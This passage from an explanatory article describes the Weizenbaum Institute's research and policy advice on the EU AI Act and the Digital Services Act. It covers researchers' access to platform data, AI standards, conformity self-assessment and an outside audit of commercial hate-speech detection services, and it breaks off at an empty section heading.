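# The Weizenbaum Institute on AI regulation: its research and advice on the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act

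## The institute and the two laws it advises on

The Weizenbaum Institute is a publicly funded research institute in Berlin. Its researchers study how digital technology changes society and advise German and European lawmakers on how to regulate it. The institute is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, a German-American computing pioneer who became a critic of the computerised society. Much of its recent advice concerns two EU laws: the AI Act, which sets duties for those who build and use AI systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms and search engines.

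### Founding, funding and people

In its Digital Agenda for 2014 to 2017, the German federal government announced an institute for the ethical, legal, economic and participatory aspects of the internet, and the federal research ministry held a competition to found it. According to *Stellungnahme zum Weizenbaum-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2024), an evaluation by the German Science and Humanities Council (Wissenschaftsrat), seven institutions from Berlin and Brandenburg won with a joint proposal, and the institute started work on 15 September 2017. Five are universities: the Free University, Humboldt University, the Technical University and the University of the Arts, all in Berlin, and the University of Potsdam. The other two are research institutes, Fraunhofer FOKUS for communication systems and the WZB for social science.

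At first the partners did all the research, and a small registered association handled support services. Since 2022 the association has taken over most of the research groups. By the end of 2025 it employed the researchers of ten groups, while partners still housed six, according to the institute's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The staff then numbered 180, including 120 researchers.

Nearly all of the institute's money is public. In 2022 the whole consortium received about €12.3 million, €11.1 million of it from the federal research ministry and most of the rest from the State of Berlin. In 2025 the association spent just under €9 million, again mostly from the ministry, but that figure excludes the groups at the partner institutions, so the lower number does not mean funding was cut. The current funding is temporary and runs to October 2027, after which the institute hopes to receive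 permanent funding from the federal government, Berlin and Brandenburg.

The research ministry is the institute's main funder, and a ministry official chairs the institute's supervisory board, which has a say in major decisions and in the research programme. Researchers at the institute sometimes assess the ministry's own bills, such as its draft Research Data Act, while the institute is asking for permanent support. These ties are relevant to the institute's advice, but they don't show that the ministry steers what the researchers write.

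The institute divides its research into four areas and describes each as a tension: participation versus new inequalities, the common good versus commercial pressure on platforms, openness versus exclusivity of knowledge, and security versus freedom in digital infrastructure. Only the fourth includes legal research. Herbert Zech and Simon Schrör lead its main legal group, Norm Setting and Decision Processes. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Norm Setting and Decision Processes*, the group studies the institutionalised procedures for applying general rules of behaviour in the digital space, and how to evaluate those procedures. Its members are lawyers, sociologists, philosophers and communication scholars.

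An earlier group, which ran from 2017 to 2022, studied how digitalisation moves rule-making from national governments to supranational and private bodies. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Shifts in Norm Setting* lists technical standards, formal law and social norms among its subjects. The interest in technical standards was useful preparation for the AI Act, under which private standards bodies write much of the technical detail.

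The people who advise on regulation work in several research areas, not only the legal one. Clara Iglesias Keller, who is in the legal area, leads a group at the WZB with the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann on how platforms and AI change power relations. Bettina Berendt, in the area on inequality, heads a group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics with Milagros Miceli at the Technical University. David Hartmann, a member of that group, tests AI systems from the outside. In 2025 he and colleagues published an evaluation of commercial content-moderation services, which found that the services both over-blocked and under-blocked hate speech aimed at particular groups. Jakob Ohme, a communication scholar, co-leads a group on digital news in the platform area. He and LK Seiling have written much of the institute's advice on researchers' access to platform data, which both hope to use themselves.

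### How the advice comes about

The institute publishes its written advice mainly in the series Weizenbaum Policy Papers, which had reached its twentieth issue by March 2026. Most issues respond to a step taken by a government or the EU, such as a draft bill or a consultation, so their subjects largely depend on lawmakers' timetables.

Going by the bylines, nine of the twenty issues of the Weizenbaum Institute's *Policy Papers* appeared in the institute's name, one of them jointly with the German Society for Law and Informatics. The other eleven have named authors. The split follows the subject fairly closely. All five papers on data access under the DSA have named authors, while the papers on the AI Act's standards, on the German law to enforce the Act and on the EU's plan to simplify its digital laws appeared in the institute's name.

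A paper published under the institute's name may be the work of only a few of its researchers. The Weizenbaum-Institut's annual report credits one such paper, on the German law implementing the EU's Data Act, to Zech and three co-authors. Policy Paper 12, written for the 2025 federal election, had a much larger group behind it. In it, 24 researchers from different disciplines made joint recommendations on digital policy for the legislative period from 2025 to 2029. Such a paper shows what a broad group could agree on, but it is probably a weaker guide to what any specialist among them would argue about a particular clause.

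The first six issues dealt with a digitalisation law in the state of Schleswig-Holstein, the EU's Data Act, a digital euro, a proposed German data institute and, twice, the genetic sequence data that countries negotiate over in biodiversity talks. Issue 7 was the first on the DSA, and issues 16 and 17 dealt with the AI Act. The series continued to cover data law alongside these newer laws, in issues 10, 13 and 18.

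Researchers also talk to officials directly, which may matter as much as the papers. In 2025 the institute and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, held six more sessions of a dialogue series on putting the AI Act into practice. Up to 90 officials from federal and state ministries and agencies attended each session, and topics included standards and the structure of supervision. Smaller meetings included breakfasts for members of parliament and their staff. These conversations leave little public record, so it is hard to tell whether a change in a bill came from the institute.

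### What the evaluators found

The Wissenschaftsrat is a council that advises German governments on science policy. In 2022, the state of Berlin asked it to evaluate the institute, also on behalf of the federal government and Brandenburg. Reviewers visited in November 2023, and the council adopted its opinion in April 2024.

The reviewers viewed the research as a whole favorably but had more mixed views of the legal research. They rated the projects in the fourth area as high in quality and often international, and wrote that the findings feed into court decisions in Germany and abroad. They also found the work too confined to single disciplines and saw great potential in opening legal scholarship to new methods and theories. The council added that the other three areas should take up regulatory questions more often. Because the legal area received so many outside requests, the reviewers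 also told its researchers to check each one against their own research agenda, a recommendation that directly affects the advisory work.

The council reported that politicians value the institute's advice highly. This is good evidence of the institute's reputation but rather weak evidence that its advice has an effect. The council recommended that the institute set targets for its advisory and outreach work and collect structured feedback to track what that work achieves. The praise also doesn't cover the institute's papers on the AI Act, which were published after the reviewers had finished. The council considered it beyond doubt that the institute has the national importance required for permanent joint funding.

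### The AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in spring 2024. It covers providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the EU market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their own work. It also covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. It does not cover military systems, systems solely for research, or private, non-professional uses.

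Legislators sorted AI by the risk it poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, counts five tiers:

- Some practices are illegal. Examples are emotion recognition at work or in schools, and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database.
- High-risk systems are legal under strict requirements.
- General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a tier of their own, with duties on transparency, intellectual property and, for the most capable, large-scale risks.
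- Limited-risk systems carry only duties of disclosure. A chatbot's provider, for instance, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else carries no new requirements.

Most of the legal argument concerns the high-risk tier, which a system can enter in two ways. It can count as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs a safety check before sale under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It can also count as high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight domains: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission can update the uses within these domains but cannot add new ones. A harmful use that fits none of the eight domains therefore stays outside the tier until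 legislators change the law.

To see how the sorting works, suppose a software company sells an employer a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates.

The program has to be an AI system. Under the Act's definition, such a system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A ranking model trained on past hiring decisions meets this requirement, but a filter with a hand-written rule to reject every application without a driving licence very likely does not.

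Ranking CVs is not a banned practice. But the vendor could break the workplace ban on emotion recognition if it added a module that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews, because the Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment.

The ranking tool is not part of a lift or a medical device, so Annex I does not apply. Annex III does, because its employment heading expressly covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The one exception is for listed systems that the provider concludes pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify. The ranking tool cannot, because it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, and the exception never applies to profiling.

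The tool is therefore high-risk, and both the software company and the employer have duties. The company, as provider, must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. Before selling the system, it must also complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets all these requirements. For employment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

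An employer that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer. A personnel department that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may also legally become a provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose that its maker did not intend. If the vendor builds its tool on someone else's language model, the maker of that model has separate duties under the general-purpose tier.

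Smuha doubts that all this will protect people much, arguing that legislators borrowed the approach of product-safety law and left crucial judgements to the providers, with too little oversight and too few remedies for those affected. The CV tool partly supports this objection, since its maker both judges whether an exception applies and certifies compliance. The applicant's right to an explanation is a real remedy, but it comes only after the decision. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties, so vendors do not yet have to do what the example describes.

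### The Digital Services Act

The 2022 DSA bases its duties on the size of a service, while the AI Act bases them on how AI is used. Every online platform has some basic duties, such as letting users report illegal content and giving reasons when it removes a post, with lighter rules for small firms. Further duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. The Commission designates these services one by one and supervises the extra duties itself. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

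The extra duties centre on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that a service may cause or worsen, for instance to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Each year the company must assess these risks, including those from its recommendation algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It must offer users a version of its recommendations that does not rely on profiling, and keep a public archive of the advertisements it has shown. Article 40 requires it to give regulators and certain researchers access to data.

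A very large platform, like the maker of the CV tool, thus starts by assessing itself. It must then admit a yearly auditor and, at least on paper, independent researchers, while the maker of the CV tool can bring its product to market without any outside check. Much of the institute's advice on both laws is about how outsiders can test what a company reports about itself.

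## 2023 to 2026: researchers' access to platform data under the Digital Services Act

When a very large platform reports that its recommendations did no harm before an election, outsiders need the platform's own data to check the claim. Before the DSA, researchers got such data if the company chose to share it, and knowing someone who worked there often helped. Others used software to scrape posts from the platforms' public pages and risked a lawsuit. The institute's Policy Paper 14, *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025), treats access to data as a condition of accountability, because regulators and researchers need it to judge whether a platform complies with the law.

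*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on Meta's platforms that illustrates what can go wrong when a company controls the research conditions. Meta worked with two dozen prominent researchers around the 2020 US election and temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election while the study was under way. The research did not reveal those changes, so it made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. According to the paper, some platforms would still prefer to test researchers' hypotheses themselves instead of sharing data.

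### Research on systemic risk

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data, but only for research that contributes to detecting, identifying and understanding systemic risks in the EU. They may also use non-public data to study whether a platform's measures against those risks work. Article 34 lists the risks: illegal content, and negative effects related to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public security, public health, minors, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being. The list is a minimum, so researchers can argue for risks it does not name.

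Ohme and Seiling (2026) say in *Finally, Access* that this definition can cover research on misinformation, political networks, algorithmic amplification and much else. But plenty of online research falls outside it. In Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025), the legal scholar Daphne Keller gives the example of a linguist who follows new slang across several sites. The linguist would have a better chance of getting data by studying slang that insults disabled people and how platforms moderate and rank it. Keller worries that researchers will reshape their projects to fit the regulators' priorities.

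### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as posts by politicians. Researchers apply to the platform, which decides whether to grant access. They do not have to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need. Keller points out that the DSA sets out no vetting procedure for this route, so the platforms have designed their own.

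Article 40(4) goes further and covers posts that a platform has removed, the results of its internal experiments and records of what individual users saw. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA, vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For most large platforms, that coordinator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In July 2025, the Commission set out the details of this process in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

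### A request for recommendation histories

To find out whether TikTok recommended extremist videos to young users before an election, researchers need records of what the app showed to individual users, which outsiders cannot see.

The team's first difficulty is not knowing what data TikTok stores. The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, and the team may also request data missing from the catalogue. It then applies through the Commission's online portal, submitting proof of employment, a declaration of independence and details of its funding, and explaining which risk it studies, which data it wants and why it needs them. It also proposes how to access the data. TikTok could transfer them to the university's servers, or the team could analyse them on a secure system run by TikTok or a third party. Seiling and colleagues expect the hardest part to be assessing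 the risks to privacy, security and confidentiality and arranging safeguards. Viewing histories can reveal a person's politics or health, so this team would probably have to accept a secure system.

The team can send the application directly to the Irish regulator or to the German coordinator, which checks that it is complete, writes an assessment and passes it on. Only the Irish regulator can decide. Within 80 working days, it must either refuse and explain why or issue a "reasoned request", a formal demand specifying which data TikTok must provide, how and for how long. The regulator publishes this demand on the portal.

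TikTok cannot refuse outright, but it has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, which might be averages for each age group instead of individual histories. That could ruin the study, since an average would hide a small number of teenagers who saw extremist videos every day. The Irish regulator has another 15 days to accept or reject the proposal.

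If TikTok disagrees with the result, it can ask for mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If it agrees, it has 20 working days to start the mediation, which may then last up to 40 more. The Berlin team takes part only if the regulator invites it. If the mediation fails, the most recent version of the reasoned request stands.

Seiling and colleagues calculate that this process takes at most 175 working days, or nearly nine months, unless the regulator has good reason to extend the first 80 days.

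### The institute's requests, 2023 to 2024

The institute's researchers began making requests two years before the Commission adopted these rules. In 2023, Ulrike Klinger, then at the European University Viadrina, and Jakob Ohme answered the Commission's call for evidence with an interim report, Policy Paper 7. The full list of 20 requests followed that October in Policy Paper 8, *What the Scientific Community Needs from Data Access under Art. 40 DSA* (Klinger and Ohme, 2023), which drew on two workshops and contributions from about 70 researchers.

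Klinger and Ohme wanted access to be free, and public data to be available without vetting. They asked for a right to scrape, because researchers can only tell whether a platform's dataset is complete by comparing it with data they collected themselves. They also wanted access for researchers outside the EU who cooperate with European colleagues, and for journalists to be able to use public data, which would require a generous reading of the rule on commercial independence. Applications were to be decided within seven days, preferably by the coordinator in the applicant's own country. That deadline was never very realistic for sensitive data, since an authority can hardly check a team's security arrangements in a week.

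Policy Paper 9 appeared in April 2024, when researchers had some experience requesting public data. *Joint paper by the Weizenbaum Institute, European University Viadrina and SNV* (Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger, 2024) reported significant hurdles, based on conversations with researchers and on voluntary reports. Some platforms drew applicants into long exchanges and made them repeatedly narrow their research purpose. By then, the Commission had asked 17 platforms how they were complying.

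In October 2024 the Commission published a draft of the delegated act, and the institute responded in December with Policy Paper 11, *Response to the Consultation on the Delegated Regulation on Data Access*. In it, Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2024) found the procedure workable and welcomed the portal, the data catalogues and the absence of fees. They had two serious objections. Under the draft, coordinators would send platforms a summary of each project, and a platform might use it to guess the research question and tamper with the data. The draft also did not specify what would happen if mediation failed, so a platform could have blocked every request by letting mediation fail.

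### What the Commission adopted

The final act met some of these requests and left others aside.

| The institute's request | Rule after July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Access for researchers outside the EU | The act sets no condition on where researchers live |
| Access to public data for journalists | The act covers only non-public data |
| Keep research questions from platforms | Applicants disclose less than in the draft, but platforms still learn the topic |
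| A rule for failed mediation | The latest version of the reasoned request stands |
| A say for researchers in mediation | Researchers take part if the coordinator invites them |
| A right for researchers to revise requests | Only platforms can ask for changes |
| Guarantees of data quality | The act provides none |

The mediation rule is probably the most valuable item, because without it platforms would have had almost a veto. The outcome is more generous to researchers outside the EU than Policy Paper 8, which had asked for access for them only in cooperation with Europeans. The Commission also dropped a clause that would have made applicants explain why they could not use other data. Many other researchers commented on the draft, so it is impossible to say how much of this the institute achieved.

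The gap on data quality is serious because researchers have nothing to compare a viewing history with. They can check a set of public posts by scraping, but if TikTok left some videos out of a viewing history, the Berlin team might never notice.

### How platforms handled requests for public data

Since early 2024 the institute has followed researchers' requests for platform data under the Digital Services Act through the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project it founded with the European University Viadrina. The foundation Stiftung Mercator funds the project. Researchers can use its online form, the *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, to report whether a platform has granted their request, rejected it or not yet decided.

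*Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives the average time to a decision as 69 days at X, 32 at TikTok and 13 at YouTube, based on 17, 13 and 3 reports respectively. Reporting is voluntary, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to report, so the figures are better evidence that long waits happen than of how common they are.

The platforms' own figures cover all applications, but outsiders cannot verify them. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, TikTok's acceptance rate rose from 34% to 76% and YouTube's from 33% to 61%. The companies did not publish common reasons for rejection, so it is unclear whether they became more lenient or applicants became better at filling in the forms. Seiling and colleagues counted 8 questions on Snap's form and 55 on Meta's, which also asked for applicants' phone numbers and dates of birth.

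### Enforcement

The Commission looks for systematic violations and doesn't rule on individual disputes over public data. By September 2025 it had opened 14 proceedings under the DSA, seven of which were partly about researchers' access. AliExpress settled its case with binding commitments to provide a research interface and ready-made datasets and to allow scraping. The Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

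The Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The reasoning became public when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee posted a partly redacted copy of the decision and called it censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026) reply in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the researcher-access part concerns only posts that are already public. Both have a stake, since Seiling coordinates the Collaboratory and X had blocked access attempts by Oliver Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch. But the facts they report come from the Commission's file.

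For five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time. The access X granted was no better than what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

The decision also met several of the institute's earlier requests. The Commission found that X may not charge researchers for access to public data, or reject them because they live outside the EU or have no institutional affiliation. X also may not use its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping. The decision helps journalists too, but leaves open whether someone who works for a commercial newspaper counts as independent of commercial interests. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a corrective plan.

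Researchers can also go to court. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, sued X in Germany and did not get the data it wanted, but the court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce in the country where they do the research. The EU's courts have yet to confirm this. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that they have not clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA at all.

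### Who decides what a systemic risk is

Critics of the DSA object that "systemic risk" is vague and that the companies do much of the interpreting. Seiling and colleagues take this criticism seriously, citing the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, who warns that corporate risk management could crowd out research in the public interest, and Natali Helberger, who argues that better procedures may end up legitimising the platforms' business model.

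X's rejections support the critics. On X's reading, a US researcher would be refused data for a study of posts about foreign influence on elections in EU and non-EU countries, because the study examines what bad actors do on X rather than how X's systems work, and because it isn't exclusively about the EU. The Commission rejected both arguments, holding that researchers may study content and use, and may look beyond the EU where this helps them understand risks within it. Small qualitative studies can qualify as well as large statistical ones.

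Seiling and colleagues also see an advantage in the open wording, because it lets the concept develop with the evidence as researchers propose risks in their applications and coordinators accept or reject them. This is a reasonable defence of a term that has to cover harms nobody has yet described, but it depends on coordinators approving requests.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have objected that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. At a conference in September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, answered that the same companies regularly sell such data (talk summarised in Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Her reply is convincing for public posts, which X was selling in bulk. It is weaker for individual viewing histories, because a leak could do serious harm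 and the users never agreed to take part in a study.

The procedure offers a better answer for those data. Applicants must show how they will protect the data, and a coordinator can require a secure system. Platforms can still object on grounds of security or trade secrets, but a public authority judges whether the objection is sound. X had also cited data protection when it refused access to researchers from outside the EU. The Commission replied that X was responsible for making transfers abroad comply with EU privacy law.

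Seiling and colleagues concede that these safeguards could limit access to the richest universities, because few universities have the servers, lawyers and security staff that sensitive data require. They suggest using infrastructure that the life sciences built for genetic data. Funding is also a problem because applicants must document it, while funders often want to know that a project will get its data before they pay for it.

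### The first vetted requests

Vetted access opened on 29 October 2025. The portal had gone online the day before, and two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied immediately. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Commission had opened its own investigation into. They asked for public posts that were hard to obtain, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines.

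On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the team had not sufficiently justified the data and periods it asked for, shown that it could keep the data secure, or explained its commercial independence and what it would publish. It also failed to prove that its members were researchers, although they worked full-time at universities, because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. The team had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the procedure fell under Irish law and the Dutch coordinator could give only a non-binding opinion.

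This is a single case, and Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance. But two members of the team had taken part in an official pilot project on Article 40, so the team was better prepared than most applicants will be. They advise applicants to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also defend the strict test because the data are so sensitive.

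Seiling and colleagues had predicted that vetting would at first be slow and strict, with few approvals. They had also warned about the dependence on Ireland, whose regulator was preparing for around 450 applications in the first six months. In summer 2026 Klinger and colleagues found that only a few platforms offered meaningful information in their data catalogues, and cited XNXX, a pornography site, as the positive example.

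In August 2026 the Commission expanded the set of services whose data researchers can request, designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, no coordinator had approved a request for non-public data by mid-September 2026, more than ten months after researchers could first apply. If so, no platform had received a reasoned request that it could contest, and the rules on amendments and mediation remained untested.

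## 2024 to 2026: standards, self-assessment and outside audits under the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but it does not say how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be, or how its maker should measure this. Technical standards are meant to supply such details. In most cases the maker then checks its own compliance. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) argue that both the standards and the self-checks leave public decisions to private bodies, and that independent outsiders should audit high-risk systems. The institute published their paper, *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, as Policy Paper 17 in November 2025.

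### From legal duty to technical rule

EU product-safety law has long set general requirements and left private standards bodies to write the technical details at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, companies that follow a standard get a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then assume that a system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it does not.

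The standards are voluntary. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool could devise its own accuracy test, but would then have to show that the test satisfies the Act. Berendt and colleagues expect most companies to follow the standards to avoid this extra cost and uncertainty, so in practice the standards can be almost as binding as law.

In May 2023 the Commission sent its request for AI standards to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards together with national bodies such as Germany's DIN and DKE. Article 40 now requires the Commission to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and an Advisory Forum with a balanced membership from industry, civil society and academia before making such a request. But legislators were still negotiating the Act in May 2023, so the Commission did not have to consult either group. The forum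 did not hold its second meeting until 16 November 2026, when it elected one co-chair for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

In January 2026 the Commission had still not approved the standards that companies need, according to Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*. On 19 October 2026 it announced that the Official Journal now listed EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A vendor that follows this standard can presume that its quality management procedures are in order, but not that its training data are representative or its rankings accurate.

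### Who writes the standards

Some of the details are ethical choices. Writing a standard on bias might require deciding whether a hiring tool should shortlist men and women at the same rate, or make mistakes about both equally often. These goals can conflict, and no measurement can show which is fairer.

Berendt and colleagues object that large international companies dominate the committees that make such choices, because they can afford to send experts. Civil society groups may comment and make proposals but cannot vote, and many have no one with the technical knowledge to take part. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The paper bases this account on the work of legal scholars and on ANEC and BEUC, two consumer organisations that want more influence for groups like themselves, and gives no breakdown of who sits on JTC 21.

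The paper is also inconsistent about the legal status of standards. It cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards are part of EU law, then says they have no legal status. More accurately, companies don't have to follow them, but doing so has legal effects.

The Commission defends the arrangement as flexible because committees can adapt standards to new technology and particular uses. Berendt and colleagues accept this advantage and do not want to abolish the arrangement. They ask for public funding so that civil society and academics can take part, and for both to have a stronger role in the procedure.

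EU institutions have since taken up parts of this criticism. In October 2026 the Commission proposed speeding up standardisation and giving smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). That addresses the dominance of large firms, but the added representation still goes to companies. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, came closer to the institute's concern on 27 November, when she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

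### Who checks the system

Article 43 specifies who carries out the conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. Any outside assessor is usually a "notified body", a testing organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Usually an outside body, under the product's own safety law |
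| Biometric systems whose provider follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems whose provider does not follow such standards | A notified body |
| Systems in the other seven domains of Annex III, such as hiring, education and migration | The provider |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

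A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and records the result. It must repeat the assessment if it changes the system substantially. The vendor of the CV tool can therefore follow a standard that other companies helped to write, and then certify that it has done so. Authorities can inspect a system once it is on the market.

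### Where the demand for outside audits comes from

David Hartmann and Bettina Berendt, who co-wrote Policy Paper 17, had developed the argument the year before in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024), which compared the AI Act with the DSA. The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's data access for vetted researchers, even for high-risk systems.

The 2024 paper sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, it hires a contractor. Third-party auditors, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, have no contract with it. The paper calls for an "audit ecosystem" in which all three kinds of auditor work side by side and share their results, so that one can find what another missed.

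The paper accepts that developers know their systems best and can correct them at any stage. But a company also has reasons to overlook problems. It can choose the fairness measure on which its product does well, or ignore an audit that threatens its business. Hired auditors may want to keep their client, and strict standards can turn an audit into a formality. The paper's example is Wirecard, a German payments company whose hired auditors repeatedly failed to uncover fraud that journalists eventually exposed.

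The paper also acknowledges problems with independent audits. Auditors may lack money or technical skill, and companies fear for their trade secrets. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, has objected that relying on such audits shifts the work onto researchers and the communities that AI harms. Hartmann and colleagues reply that outside audits should supplement the work of regulators and companies, and that these audits need public funding. They also want a legal right to test high-risk systems, at least by sending them inputs and observing the outputs, and legal protection for testers against lawsuits.

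### What one outside audit found

Hartmann then took part in such an audit. For *Lost in Moderation*, presented at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that detect hate speech. A website sends such a service a comment and receives a score for how likely the comment is to be hateful. The researchers could not inspect the models, so they sent about five million queries between March and August 2024 and studied the responses.

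They used four collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. The table gives the error rates for two of them, Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Civil Comments has long comments with mostly explicit hate, while SBIC has more stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hate missed |
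|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services missed more hate in the collection where it was less explicit. To find out why, the researchers changed only the word for a group in about 35,000 sentences, for example replacing a term for a minority with one for the majority. This changed the scores, most strongly for words such as "gay". The services had apparently learned to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of hate. A third collection included 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400.

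The results for Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, are the best argument for outside audits. In its own tests, Jigsaw had reported scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on a measure of how reliably a service scores hateful comments above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a collection Jigsaw itself had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three collections. Jigsaw's figures were not false, but they did not show how the service would do on other kinds of text.

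Companies could fairly object to some of the error rates. Customers choose the score at which they block a comment, and a different threshold would have produced different errors. Some of the labels are also disputable. Two of the researchers reread about 2,000 of the errors and judged that 7 to 12% of the text counted as missed hate, depending on the service, was not hateful. The audit also covers only English text and the services as they were in 2024. These objections do not account for the drop in Perspective's results, because the drop is large and the measure does not depend on a threshold.

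The audit is a less direct argument for changing Article 43. Policy Paper 17 gives hate speech detection as an example of a high-risk system, but Annex III does not list content moderation, so the audits the paper proposes for high-risk systems would not cover these services. The researchers also needed no legal right of access, since anyone can use the services, some of them for free. Outsiders often cannot get this kind of access to hiring software, so a right to test would make the most difference there.

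### The five recommendations

Policy Paper 17 grew out of a public forum that the institute held on evaluating, auditing and certifying AI. It addresses most of its recommendations to the German government:

- **Outside audits.** Germany should press the Commission to require independent audits of high-risk systems, both before and after they go on sale. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to do this for the seven self-assessed domains by delegated act, without a new law.
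- **Participation.** The government should fund pilot audits that involve the people an AI system affects. Some public bodies and companies must already assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, but they do not have to ask those people.
- **Repeat audits.** Auditors should return regularly, because systems and their surroundings change. A hate speech filter, for instance, has to cope with new slurs. A central register should collect the results.
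- **Redress.** Public money should support organisations that help people complain about AI systems or go to court.
- **Standards.** Civil society and academics should get funding and a stronger role in the standards bodies.

The first recommendation would change the most, but the paper is inconsistent about its scope. The detailed version calls for audits of all high-risk systems, while the summary limits them to cases where self-assessment is insufficient.

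### The case for self-assessment

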